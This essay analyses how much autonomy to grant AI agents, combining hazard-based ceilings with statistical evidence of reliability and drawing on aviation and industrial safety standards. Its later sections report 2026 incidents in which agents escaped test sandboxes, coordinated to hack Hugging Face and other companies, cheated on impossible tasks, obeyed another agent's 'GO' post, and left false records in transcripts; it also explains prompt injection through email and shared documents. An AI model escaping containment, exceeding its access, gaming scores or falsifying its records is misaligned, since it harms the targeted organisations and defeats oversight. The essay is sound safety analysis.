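The effect on errors depends on how good the agent already is. Let *e* be the share of its outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is:

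*e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f*

Suppose the reviewer corrects 90% of errors and spoils one correct output in 1,000. These figures are invented.

| Errors per 100,000 outputs before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 199 |
| 100 | 110 |
| 10 | 101 |

The reviewer removes four-fifths of a poor agent's errors but increases a very good agent's error rate tenfold. Review stops helping when the agent's error rate falls to about one in 900. A review rule that made sense for an older model can therefore do harm when applied to a more accurate one.

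The calculation's main weakness is that it counts every error equally. A reviewer who introduces a hundred typing mistakes but prevents one deletion of a live database is worth keeping. The argument for removing review is therefore strong where mistakes do little damage and weakens as the possible damage grows.

### How users extend autonomy

Users seem to follow a version of this policy without being required to. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code were more likely than new users to give it full automatic approval, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop. Many experienced users had apparently stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something looked wrong.

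The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that improved model capability was not the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

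These figures show how trust develops, but they are weaker evidence that the trust is deserved. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the tool, leaving mostly satisfied people among the experienced users. Experience also teaches people mostly about common errors. Even after hundreds of successful sessions, Grigorev would have had little idea what the agent would do with an old state file in the wrong folder.

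### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

The best-known measurements of agents' skill support giving them longer tasks. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

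An agent with a 27-hour horizon can often finish more than three working days of a specialist's work, so a rule that a person must check it every hour may waste much of its value. But the figure marks 50% success, and few organisations would accept that rate for anything important. A simple model shows how quickly the horizon shrinks at higher standards. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to:

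| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |
| 99.99% | 14 seconds |

These are only rough indications, because real agents do not fail so evenly. Time horizons also count every failure equally, however much harm it does. One agent may fail half its tasks by giving wrong answers that a test catches and nobody uses, while another finishes 99.9% of its tasks and wipes a server in the remaining 0.1%. Measuring an error that rare would take far more trials than such tests include.

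Longer horizons could increase the danger of each run. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of making a destructive error in each hour of work, and its developers improve everything except that error rate. If users then let it run for 27 hours instead of one, each run is about 27 times as likely to include such an error. People also have fewer occasions to notice that something is going wrong.

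### Skill without good conduct

Giving freedom to skilled agents also assumes that they will use their skill as people intended, which training does not guarantee. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A flawed environment can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if a checking program accepts any code that produces a certain file, a model that only creates the file earns the same reward as one that fixes the fault. Further training may then make the model both better at programming and more inclined to cheat.

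Some of the most skilled agents have behaved badly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026 needed considerable skill to do it. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

Good behaviour in tests may also become less informative as agents become more skilled. Pachocki expects more capable models to recognise more often when they are being trained or evaluated, and expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse. An agent that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards.

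The developers' policies reflect this distinction. Anthropic's list of evidence that could support a safety argument includes tests showing that a model could not carry out sabotage unnoticed and signs that it lacks "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Google DeepMind can accept a model that has reached its tracked level for AI research and misalignment if staff judge it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

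## The case for using both

An agent with a good test record could still destroy just as much, and limiting its reach does not show how well it will handle the access it keeps. Under the combined view, the hazard of an action therefore determines how much proof it requires, and evidence about the system determines whether it has met that requirement. An agent that renames files in a sandbox needs almost no proof, while one that can erase a hospital's records needs a great deal. Engineers of aircraft, industrial plants and cars have worked this way for decades.

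### Standards graded by severity

Aircraft designers ask what would happen if a function failed, and use the answer to assign it a *design assurance level* from A to E. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for those whose failure would not affect safety. The level determines how much work the developer must do. Under DO-178C, the guide for aircraft software, a developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The program that runs the cabin films therefore needs far less proof than the flight-control software, even if it is just as well written.

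A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely is called catastrophic, and it must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire service life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, convert this requirement into a rate. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the rate can be no higher than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

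IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Engineers estimate how much risk the safety system has to remove, and a larger reduction requires a higher level. For systems that act only in an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, the standard limits the chance of failure each time they are needed, and for systems that work continuously, the standard limits failures per hour.

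The car standard, ISO 26262, rates each dangerous fault on three scales. *Severity* is how badly people could be hurt, *exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and *controllability* is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, though minor risks get no level. A steering failure at motorway speed might get the worst rating on all three scales, which would make it ASIL D. A fault that was equally severe and hard to control, but mattered only in very rare situations, would be ASIL A.

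| Scheme | Target at the strictest level | Target at a lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Level A: about 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Level C: 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| IEC 61508, continuous operation | SIL 4: under 1 in 100 million per hour | SIL 1: under 1 in 100,000 per hour |
| IEC 61508, emergency operation | SIL 4: under 1 in 10,000 demands | SIL 1: under 1 in 10 demands |
| ISO 26262, random hardware faults | ASIL D: under 1 in 100 million per hour | ASIL B: under 1 in 10 million per hour |

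For software, the schemes mostly prescribe methods of design, review and testing because programming mistakes, unlike hardware faults, do not appear at random. A good record can help a developer show that a product meets its required level, but it doesn't lower that level.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want a similar target for AI in nuclear command. They cite the benchmark that American regulators set for reactors in 1986, which was less than one large radioactive release per million years of operation. They suggest that nuclear powers keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year, and estimate that risk by tracing each way an error could spread. If an AI system reported a false attack once in ten years, backup systems missed one such error in 1,000, and human operators accepted one in 100 of those that remained, the risk from this fault alone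 would be one in a million a year, ten times the proposed limit. Saltini and Pan consider promises of human control inadequate without such a figure, though they accept that nobody may be able to calculate it with confidence.

### Three million clean trials

Testing can show directly that a failure is rare only if the tester runs enough trials. Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of a serious error in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a failure chance below one in a million at 95% confidence, the tester needs a run so long that an agent failing exactly one time in a million would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

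*(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

*n ≥ about 3,000,000*

Dividing three by a failure rate gives roughly the number of error-free trials needed to show that a system probably fails less often than that. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this shortcut to a target of one in a billion, which takes three billion error-free runs. Conversely, an agent that passes 300 trials without an error has shown only that it probably fails less than 1% of the time. For a target of one in a million, a single error during the test would raise the number of trials needed from three million to about 4.7 million.

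Showing that an agent that makes irreversible payments or deletions has a serious error rate below one in a million would take three million realistic attempts without a serious mistake. If each took an hour, 1,000 copies running day and night would need 125 days. Someone would also have to mark the results, and a checking program that overlooked serious errors could make the agent look safer than it was. Even one in a million may be too high, because an agent that took 10,000 irreversible actions a day would then make a serious error about every 100 days.

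Testing on this scale is practical for some simple systems. The designers of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), showing this with 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. The same formula gives about 46,000.

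### Why aircraft need less testing

Aircraft makers cannot confirm by testing alone that a system fails only once in a billion hours, because the test would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that manufacturers rely instead on understanding the system. Developers identify the hazards, design against them, and write a structured argument that the critical parts contain no dangerous faults, which leaves much less to establish by testing.

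If assessors know nothing about a system except that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* is only about even. If they are already 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. They also don't need to predict the aircraft type's whole life at once. For the first year, with few aircraft flying, they might need confidence in only 100,000 hours, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Experience from that year then supports a prediction for the next, when the fleet is larger. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) reports that Airbus A320-series aircraft had made more than 62 million flights by then, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000.

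AI agents may not qualify for this tenfold reduction. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can understand a trained neural network well enough to argue that it has no dangerous faults. Without such an argument, an agent that has made 3,000 deletions without an error has roughly an even chance of making at least one error in the next 3,000. A gradual rollout still helps when early mistakes do little harm, but if the first mistake could be a disaster, the rollout itself risks causing it.

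Bloomfield and Rushby would put simpler, well-understood components around the AI to block dangerous behaviour. This can greatly reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that engineers have proved safe except in a small share of cases. If that share is one in 1,000, meeting a target failure rate of one in a million takes 3,000 trials without a failure instead of three million, provided the testers draw them from the unproved cases. For a payment agent, a bank rule that rejects unapproved recipients could block some of the dangerous behaviour. This is a strong practical reason to combine the two approaches, because the agent's test record no longer has to cover the dangerous actions that a limit on reach rules out.

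### When test evidence stops applying

The three-million figure assumes that the trials resemble real use and do not repeat one another. If testers run 3,000 situations 1,000 times each, and the agent always responds the same way to a given situation, they have only 3,000 independent results, which support a failure chance of one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that in some cases no number of clean runs is enough. An assessor also needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for the clean record.

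Replacing the model also breaks the assumption that the trials tested the system in use. A better average score for the new model doesn't solve this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that consistency has improved little between model generations, although safety has improved noticeably. If the tests take 125 days, the developer may release a successor before they finish. New instructions, tools or stored memories can also change an agent's behavior, even if the model stays the same.

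An adversary makes the risk even harder to estimate. Suppose only one web page in a billion would trick an agent into sending money to a thief. The agent might never open such a page in ordinary browsing. But an attacker who finds one can send it to every agent of that kind, and the failure rate on that page could be close to 100%. Trials drawn from normal use therefore cannot put an upper limit on this risk. An agent that recognises tests and behaves differently in them causes a similar problem.

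### The lower of two limits

These weaknesses are a reason not to let test evidence decide everything. The combined rule is:

*granted autonomy = the lower of the ceiling set by hazard and the level earned by evidence*

Suppose an organisation uses four levels of autonomy, invented here for illustration. At level 1 the agent only makes suggestions, and at level 2 it acts after a person approves each action. At level 3 it acts alone while a person watches and can interrupt, and at level 4 it runs unattended. The organisation sets a ceiling of 4 for editing a test server and 2 for deleting records from a live database that has no backup. It also requires stronger evidence for the database, so an agent with the same test results gets a lower level there. The skilled agent in the table has completed 30,000 trials without an error, and the unskilled one gets one task in 20 wrong.

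| Agent and task | Ceiling set by hazard | Level earned by evidence | Combined rule | Competence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, test server | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unskilled, test server | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Skilled, live database | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Unskilled, live database | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A rule based on reach alone would grant the ceiling in every row, so both agents would get level 2 on the live database. If the person approving the deletions missed one error in ten, one in 200 of the unskilled agent's actions would still be a wrong deletion, so the combined rule lets that agent only make suggestions. A rule based on competence alone doesn't account for the task, so it would let the skilled agent run unattended on the live database and hold the unskilled agent back on the test server, where its mistakes do little harm.

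Some systems already work partly this way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing jobs. They can read data and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking, but they need approval to submit a job or write anywhere else. The developers would let an agent resubmit a repaired job unattended only after evidence that it could do so reliably without human correction. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it. Each step up after the first requires more evidence, and an agent automatically drops a level if, for example, a model upgrade makes its results worse.

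### Whether skill can buy access

One objection is that combining the factors lets companies trade one against the other. Suppose a company scores an agent's competence and the safety of its access, each out of 100, and requires an average of at least 50. An agent that scores 85 for competence but only 10 for safety, because its access is very dangerous, averages 47.5 and fails. If a new model raises its competence score to 95, the average becomes 52.5 and the agent gets the access, although an error could do just as much harm as before.

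Expected harm allows the same trade. If the developer says that a new model cuts the chance of a billion-dollar loss from one in a million to one in a billion, the expected harm of each action falls from $1,000 to $1. Confirming that claim through testing would take three billion trials without a failure. A combined score is therefore most likely to mislead where the possible harm is greatest, because small errors in the estimated failure rate matter most there.

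Taking the lower of two limits avoids this trade, because extra skill cannot raise the limit set by danger. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, express this idea mathematically and say there must be "a bound that no performance can move". When a person authorizes an agent, they fix the set of effects it may ever have under that grant. Evidence can later activate more of that set, but a monitor outside the agent removes anything beyond it.

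Even an agent that forged all its evidence provably could not exceed the ceiling, provided the monitor checks every protected action and the agent cannot alter the monitor. A system that lets good performance remove the last restriction has no such guarantee. If an agent can produce the evidence for each promotion itself, the system is only as safe as its highest level, even while the agent is still on the lowest. A person choosing a ceiling should therefore ask whether they could accept the worst use of everything below it. Promotion to the most dangerous permissions should depend on something outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature, so that the agent cannot reach them by itself.

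Zhang and Zhang also separate the ceiling from the question of whether an old authorization still applies. Each grant lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. A change in the task alone can be enough, so a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it needs new authorization even if its model and tools are the same. The argument is formal, and Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often such changes cause trouble or how many harmless ones would interrupt people's work.

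The fixed ceiling answers the objection well when the agent itself seeks more access. It is weaker against the agent's owner, who can issue a new grant with a higher ceiling after a few successful months. Zhang and Zhang leave the choice of ceiling to policy, noting that a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work. The rule still forces somebody to set the limit openly, instead of letting it rise automatically with a score.

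Supporters of a combined approach disagree about whether enough proof of safety should ever raise a ceiling on autonomy. Saltini and Pan would accept any arrangement that met their safety target, while a fixed ceiling would forbid some actions however strong the proof. For the gravest hazards, the two positions lead to the same answer today because nobody can supply the proof. They would lead to different answers if researchers could verify AI systems without billions of trials. Where a system's skill counts as a danger, greater skill can also be a reason to lower the ceiling.

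### Authority that depends on current evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a working prototype that sets an agent's authority in four steps:

1. The responsible person declares a ceiling.
2. The system checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid, and whether it applies to the current model, tools and conditions.
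3. It works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports.
4. A policy turns those claims into permitted actions, spending limits and a level of autonomy, none of which can exceed the ceiling.

Shajari tested the prototype on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The declared ceiling was $30,000 per order, but the evidence and policy limited live orders to $10,000. The test then moved the market into conditions that the agent's evaluations had not covered, so the evaluations no longer applied, though they were still genuine and in date. The system cut the limit to $1,000, withdrew live trading and let the agent only propose practice orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority. In another test, replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, because the old evaluations covered a different model.

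The prototype also handles actions that were approved before a change in authority but not yet carried out. Each change in authority creates a new version number, and every order carries the number that was current when it was approved. In the test, an order approved before a cut in authority never reached the broker. Changing the dashboard's colour theme did not affect authority, as intended.

In scripted tests in one field, software applied the combined rule quickly and consistently, but the results do not show that the limits were right. The responsible person declares the ceiling and need not base it on hazard, so a careless owner could set it at $30 million. The policy matters just as much. When Shajari gave the system a more risk-tolerant policy, with the same evidence missing, the agent could still trade live with a $5,000 limit.

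### What official frameworks use

Singapore's framework relies mainly on reach and hazard. Besides reversibility, its risk factors include the field's tolerance for error and the agent's access to sensitive data, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. It also recommends testing the agent's competence before deployment, by checking whether it completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly, and then introducing it gradually. This is close to the combined rule, although the framework is guidance and sets no numerical targets like those for aircraft.

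A framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, several organisations may share rules, or the agents may operate on the open internet with no common authority. This comes closest to sorting by reach, because each successive category places agents further beyond the controls of the organisation that deployed them.

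The American work is not yet based on either factor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to address interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also issued a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents, and sought views from finance, health care and education. Such standards could help a company establish which agent is acting and who authorized it. A company needs both facts to enforce any limit, but neither determines how strict the limit should be.

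The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. An excellent program for screening job applicants is in the same class as a poor one. The provider of a high-risk system must then show, with evidence about the system itself, that it meets requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The Act has no separate class for agents. An agent that organises a manager's files may fall outside the high-risk class, while the same software used to rank job applicants would normally fall within it.

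For general-purpose models, the Act relies on competence instead. Developers have extra duties if a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An agent that ranks job applicants with such a model may therefore come under both sets of rules, one for the agent's supplier and one for the model's developer.

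## Whether reach can be measured and held

A hazard-based ceiling on autonomy is useful only if someone can work out what an agent can reach. Critics point out that a skilled agent can get into systems that nobody gave it access to. If skill extends reach, an administrator can't determine how much harm an agent could do without knowing how skilled it is. Even when an agent stays within its permissions, a list of its tools understates its reach, because permissions combine, one password can lead to others, and people act on what the agent tells them.

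### Three harmless permissions

Suppose a company permits an agent to add suppliers to the approved list in its purchasing system, submit invoices, and record that goods have arrived. The agent has no permission to pay anyone, but the company's software automatically pays any invoice that comes from an approved supplier and matches a delivery record.

Each permission is harmless alone. Adding a supplier to the list moves no money, the software rejects invoices from unknown suppliers, and a delivery record has no effect without an invoice. To see what the three permissions allow together, an administrator starts with a set containing them and keeps adding whatever the agent could bring about using what is already in it.

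| Round | What the set gains | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Adding suppliers, submitting invoices, recording deliveries | The company granted them |
| 1 | An approved supplier with any bank account | Adding suppliers |
| 2 | An invoice the software accepts, and a matching delivery record | The new supplier, plus the other two permissions |
| 3 | A payment to that bank account | The automatic payment rule |
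| 4 | Nothing | The set is complete |

The agent can therefore pay anyone, although none of its permissions mentions payment. If the company withdrew the permission to record deliveries, the path would stop in round 2. Accountants have long divided these jobs among different employees so that no one employee can complete such a path.

Reviewing permissions one at a time misses such paths. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of them and 1,140 groups of three. A computer can avoid examining every group by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. But if a rule is missing, the resulting set of things the agent can reach will be too small.

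Passwords are a common source of missing rules. Suppose the company withdraws the delivery permission but lets the agent read a shared folder where a colleague once saved the warehouse login. The set gains the login, then the power to record deliveries, and then the payment, though nobody decided to grant any of these. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorized there.

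An agent's skill also adds rules for working out what it can reach. If it can find an unknown flaw in any program it contacts, everything connected to that program counts as reachable. An administrator could allow for this by calculating the agent's minimum reach, with every access control working, and its maximum reach, with all of them failing. The maximum would include everything connected to the agent by a cable, network or shared service.

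Finding the maximum requires no estimate of skill, which supports setting limits by reach. But for an agent on an ordinary office computer, the maximum includes most of the internet, so an assistant that drafts letters would have the same hazard rating as an agent that runs servers. To get a useful answer between the two extremes, the administrator has to judge which locks this particular agent is competent enough to defeat.

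### Reach through people

An agent that cannot change a system may still be able to advise someone who can. Bonifield, writing for The Verge, describes a case at Meta in which an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent also posted a reply on its own. Its advice was inaccurate and led to employees having unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled any user data.

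*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) gives other examples. Lawyers filed a court document citing nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT. A professor insisted on failing students because ChatGPT wrongly claimed to have written their papers. A woman lost €830,000 after AI-generated photos and news articles helped convince her that she was dating an actor.

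The cases of the lawyers and the professor show that an agent can act through people without any skill at persuasion, if it makes confident mistakes that they don't check. In the fraud case, however, somebody made the material to deceive the victim, and better material would presumably deceive more people. Reach through people therefore grows with competence, and it would grow further if, as Stix and colleagues fear, advanced systems learned to talk users into giving them more access. An administrator can list the people who read an agent's output and what each of them can do, but nobody can calculate how often they will follow its advice.

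### The Rule of Two

Developers need a way to spot dangerous combinations without mapping a whole company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Meta calls this an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse such instructions, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in a single session:

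- A: it processes inputs that may be untrustworthy;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person has to approve what it does, or its actions have to pass some other reliable check.

In Meta's example, an email assistant opens a spam message containing instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The developer can let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also swap properties partway through a session. For example, it might search the web without access to private data, then permanently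 lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require measuring skill, but it is also narrow. If the purchasing agent reads only the company's own documents, it has properties B and C and satisfies the rule, but it can still pay a stranger by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

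Several agents together can also have a combination of properties that none of them has alone. Suppose one agent reads web pages and writes summaries in a shared document, and another reads that document, has access to customer files and sends emails. If the second agent's developer treats the document as trustworthy, each agent counts as having only two properties. But the first agent can copy an instruction hidden on a web page into the document, and the second can follow it and email the customer files to an outsider.

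### Small steps that add up

Reach also depends on how many actions an agent takes. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a paper on military AI agents, argues that tool calls which are minor and authorized individually can together pass a point of no return. Sahoo proposes an *irreversibility budget*. Every call *a* has a score *ι(a)* between 0 and 1, and the system keeps a running total:

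*total after t calls = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)*

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. Groups of agents also have a shared budget. In Sahoo's illustration, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each but a group budget of 25, so the group has to stop before all eight have used their individual budgets, which add up to 40.

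The running total catches gradual accumulation, but a fixed score for each action can miss how actions interact. Deleting a database does little harm while a backup exists, and so does deleting the backup while the database exists. If each action scores 0.1, the two together use only 0.2 of a budget of 5, yet the data is permanently lost. A better score would depend on what the agent had already done and which copies remained, which again raises the problem of knowing the state of the whole system.

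Osogami avoids that problem by counting steps. Designers can usually recognise a harmful single action and exclude it, and combining a few actions may add little risk. But nobody can be sure the same holds for thousands or millions of steps that an agent has chosen to achieve a goal. In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take *T* steps in a row without a person involved only if people already know that every sequence of *T* − 1 steps carries very low risk.

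The number of sequences makes this hard to establish. An agent with 20 possible actions has 400 two-step sequences and about 10 trillion ten-step ones, so testers would have to argue that most sequences resemble the few they had tested. A safe sequence can also become disastrous when conditions change. `terraform destroy` would have deleted only duplicates before the old state file arrived on Grigorev's laptop. Osogami accepts that the reasoning assumes normal starting conditions.

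Still, there is some evidence that longer runs carry more risk. OpenAI investigated how its agents came to attack another company in July 2026 and found that a model was more likely to probe the limits of its sandbox the longer it worked on a task.

### The break-ins of 2026

Developers measure a model's hacking skill in closed test environments, often with its normal safeguards switched off. In 2026, agents in several of these tests reached real organisations' systems, mostly because people were wrong about what the agents could access.

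| Who ran the test | What they assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each agent worked alone | The agents shared a service that did not keep its users apart |
| OpenAI | The agents could not get onto the internet | That service had an internet connection and undiscovered flaws |
| Anthropic and Meta, with an outside contractor | The models had no internet access | Misconfigurations had left the connection open |

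OpenAI let its agents install software from a package service it hosted itself, so that they would not need to contact the internet directly. OpenAI says the agents left each other messages there using credentials it had issued, without exploiting any flaw. This began in May during training, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether anyone had it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what followed in July. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private code repositories.

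Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. The attack therefore did not raise their scores.

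A list of one agent's permissions would not have shown that the group could do more together than its members could separately. METR's investigators concluded that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

Agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it judged that an action against Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. Other agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part.

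The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents. A later search found another, from January. In all four, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the machine was online. The models needed no new discovery to get out, and the first three incidents involved only basic techniques.

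The models handled the contradiction differently. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but decided the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, but by September it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

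Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Meta said that Irregular, an independent testing company, had misconfigured the test (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Four developers thus depended on one contractor, the kind of common cause that can defeat several safeguards at once.

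The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Out-Law News reports that the institute deliberately included internet access in the test and had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The testers knew what the agents could reach, but this did not prevent the harm because nobody had used that knowledge to set permissions.

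### Missing boundaries and broken ones

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration errors, and the OpenAI case to an agent that found a previously unknown vulnerability. The two causes support opposite sides of the argument about reach and competence.

The cases where the boundary was missing support limits on reach. Someone could have discovered the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the test, without knowing anything about the model. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. A model that could not hack would have done little damage with an open connection, but closing the connection would have stopped even a skilled one.

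These cases also show how unreliable a written account of what a system can reach can be. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but nobody at the company noticed it until August. The organisations that used the tests specialised in AI security or employed people who did. An ordinary business that trusts its own network diagram is unlikely to do better, so it should test its boundaries as well as document them.

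Where an agent broke through a working boundary, the evidence favours the view that reach depends on competence. OpenAI could have listed every permission correctly and still misjudged what the agent could reach, because it would have assumed that the package service did only what its makers intended. OpenAI says that agents can combine permissions, credentials and vulnerabilities into paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately." Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* describes an earlier case that also involved skill, in which the model Claude Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox during a test.

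Supporters of limits on reach can partly answer this objection. The package service was connected to the internet, so an estimate of the system's maximum reach that assumed every barrier would fail would have included the internet from the start. OpenAI effectively adopted that view afterwards when it removed the service from the research environment and, at first, denied all outbound network access. But OpenAI had provided the service because agents need software to do useful work, and a rule against every indirect connection would also prevent much of that work.

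In the same incident, the boundary between agents was missing rather than broken. METR's investigators understood that the package service was never explicitly designed to keep its users apart. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, compares this to personal agents that share email, Slack or documents, which he says have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. Companies that deploy many agents on the same shared tools may be assuming, as OpenAI did, that the agents are kept apart, without noticing that they are making this assumption.

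Reach and competence do not fully explain models' tendency to compromise infrastructure. When OpenAI later gave models ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, that tendency could fall more than a hundredfold in the same evaluation. The models were no less skilled, so most of the difference must have come from how they behaved and what the software allowed.

### Whether any boundary can hold

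The strongest sceptical claim is that no boundary will hold against a system much more capable than the people who built it. The system needs only one path that defenders have failed to close. It may find flaws that its designers cannot imagine, and where the software is sound, it may persuade someone to let it through. An administrator would have to assume that such a system could reach everything, and would learn nothing from ranking its deployments by reach.

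Large numbers of agents make the problem worse. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out during a run, independently of the others. A single agent will almost certainly fail. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%*

If the agents can share discoveries, one agent's escape may free the rest. Raising each agent's chance of escaping to one in 100 makes it almost certain that at least one will escape.

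The events of July give the sceptics some support. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Monitoring was not completely secure either. About 7% of the transcripts that METR's investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records they found were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out having missed larger ones. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

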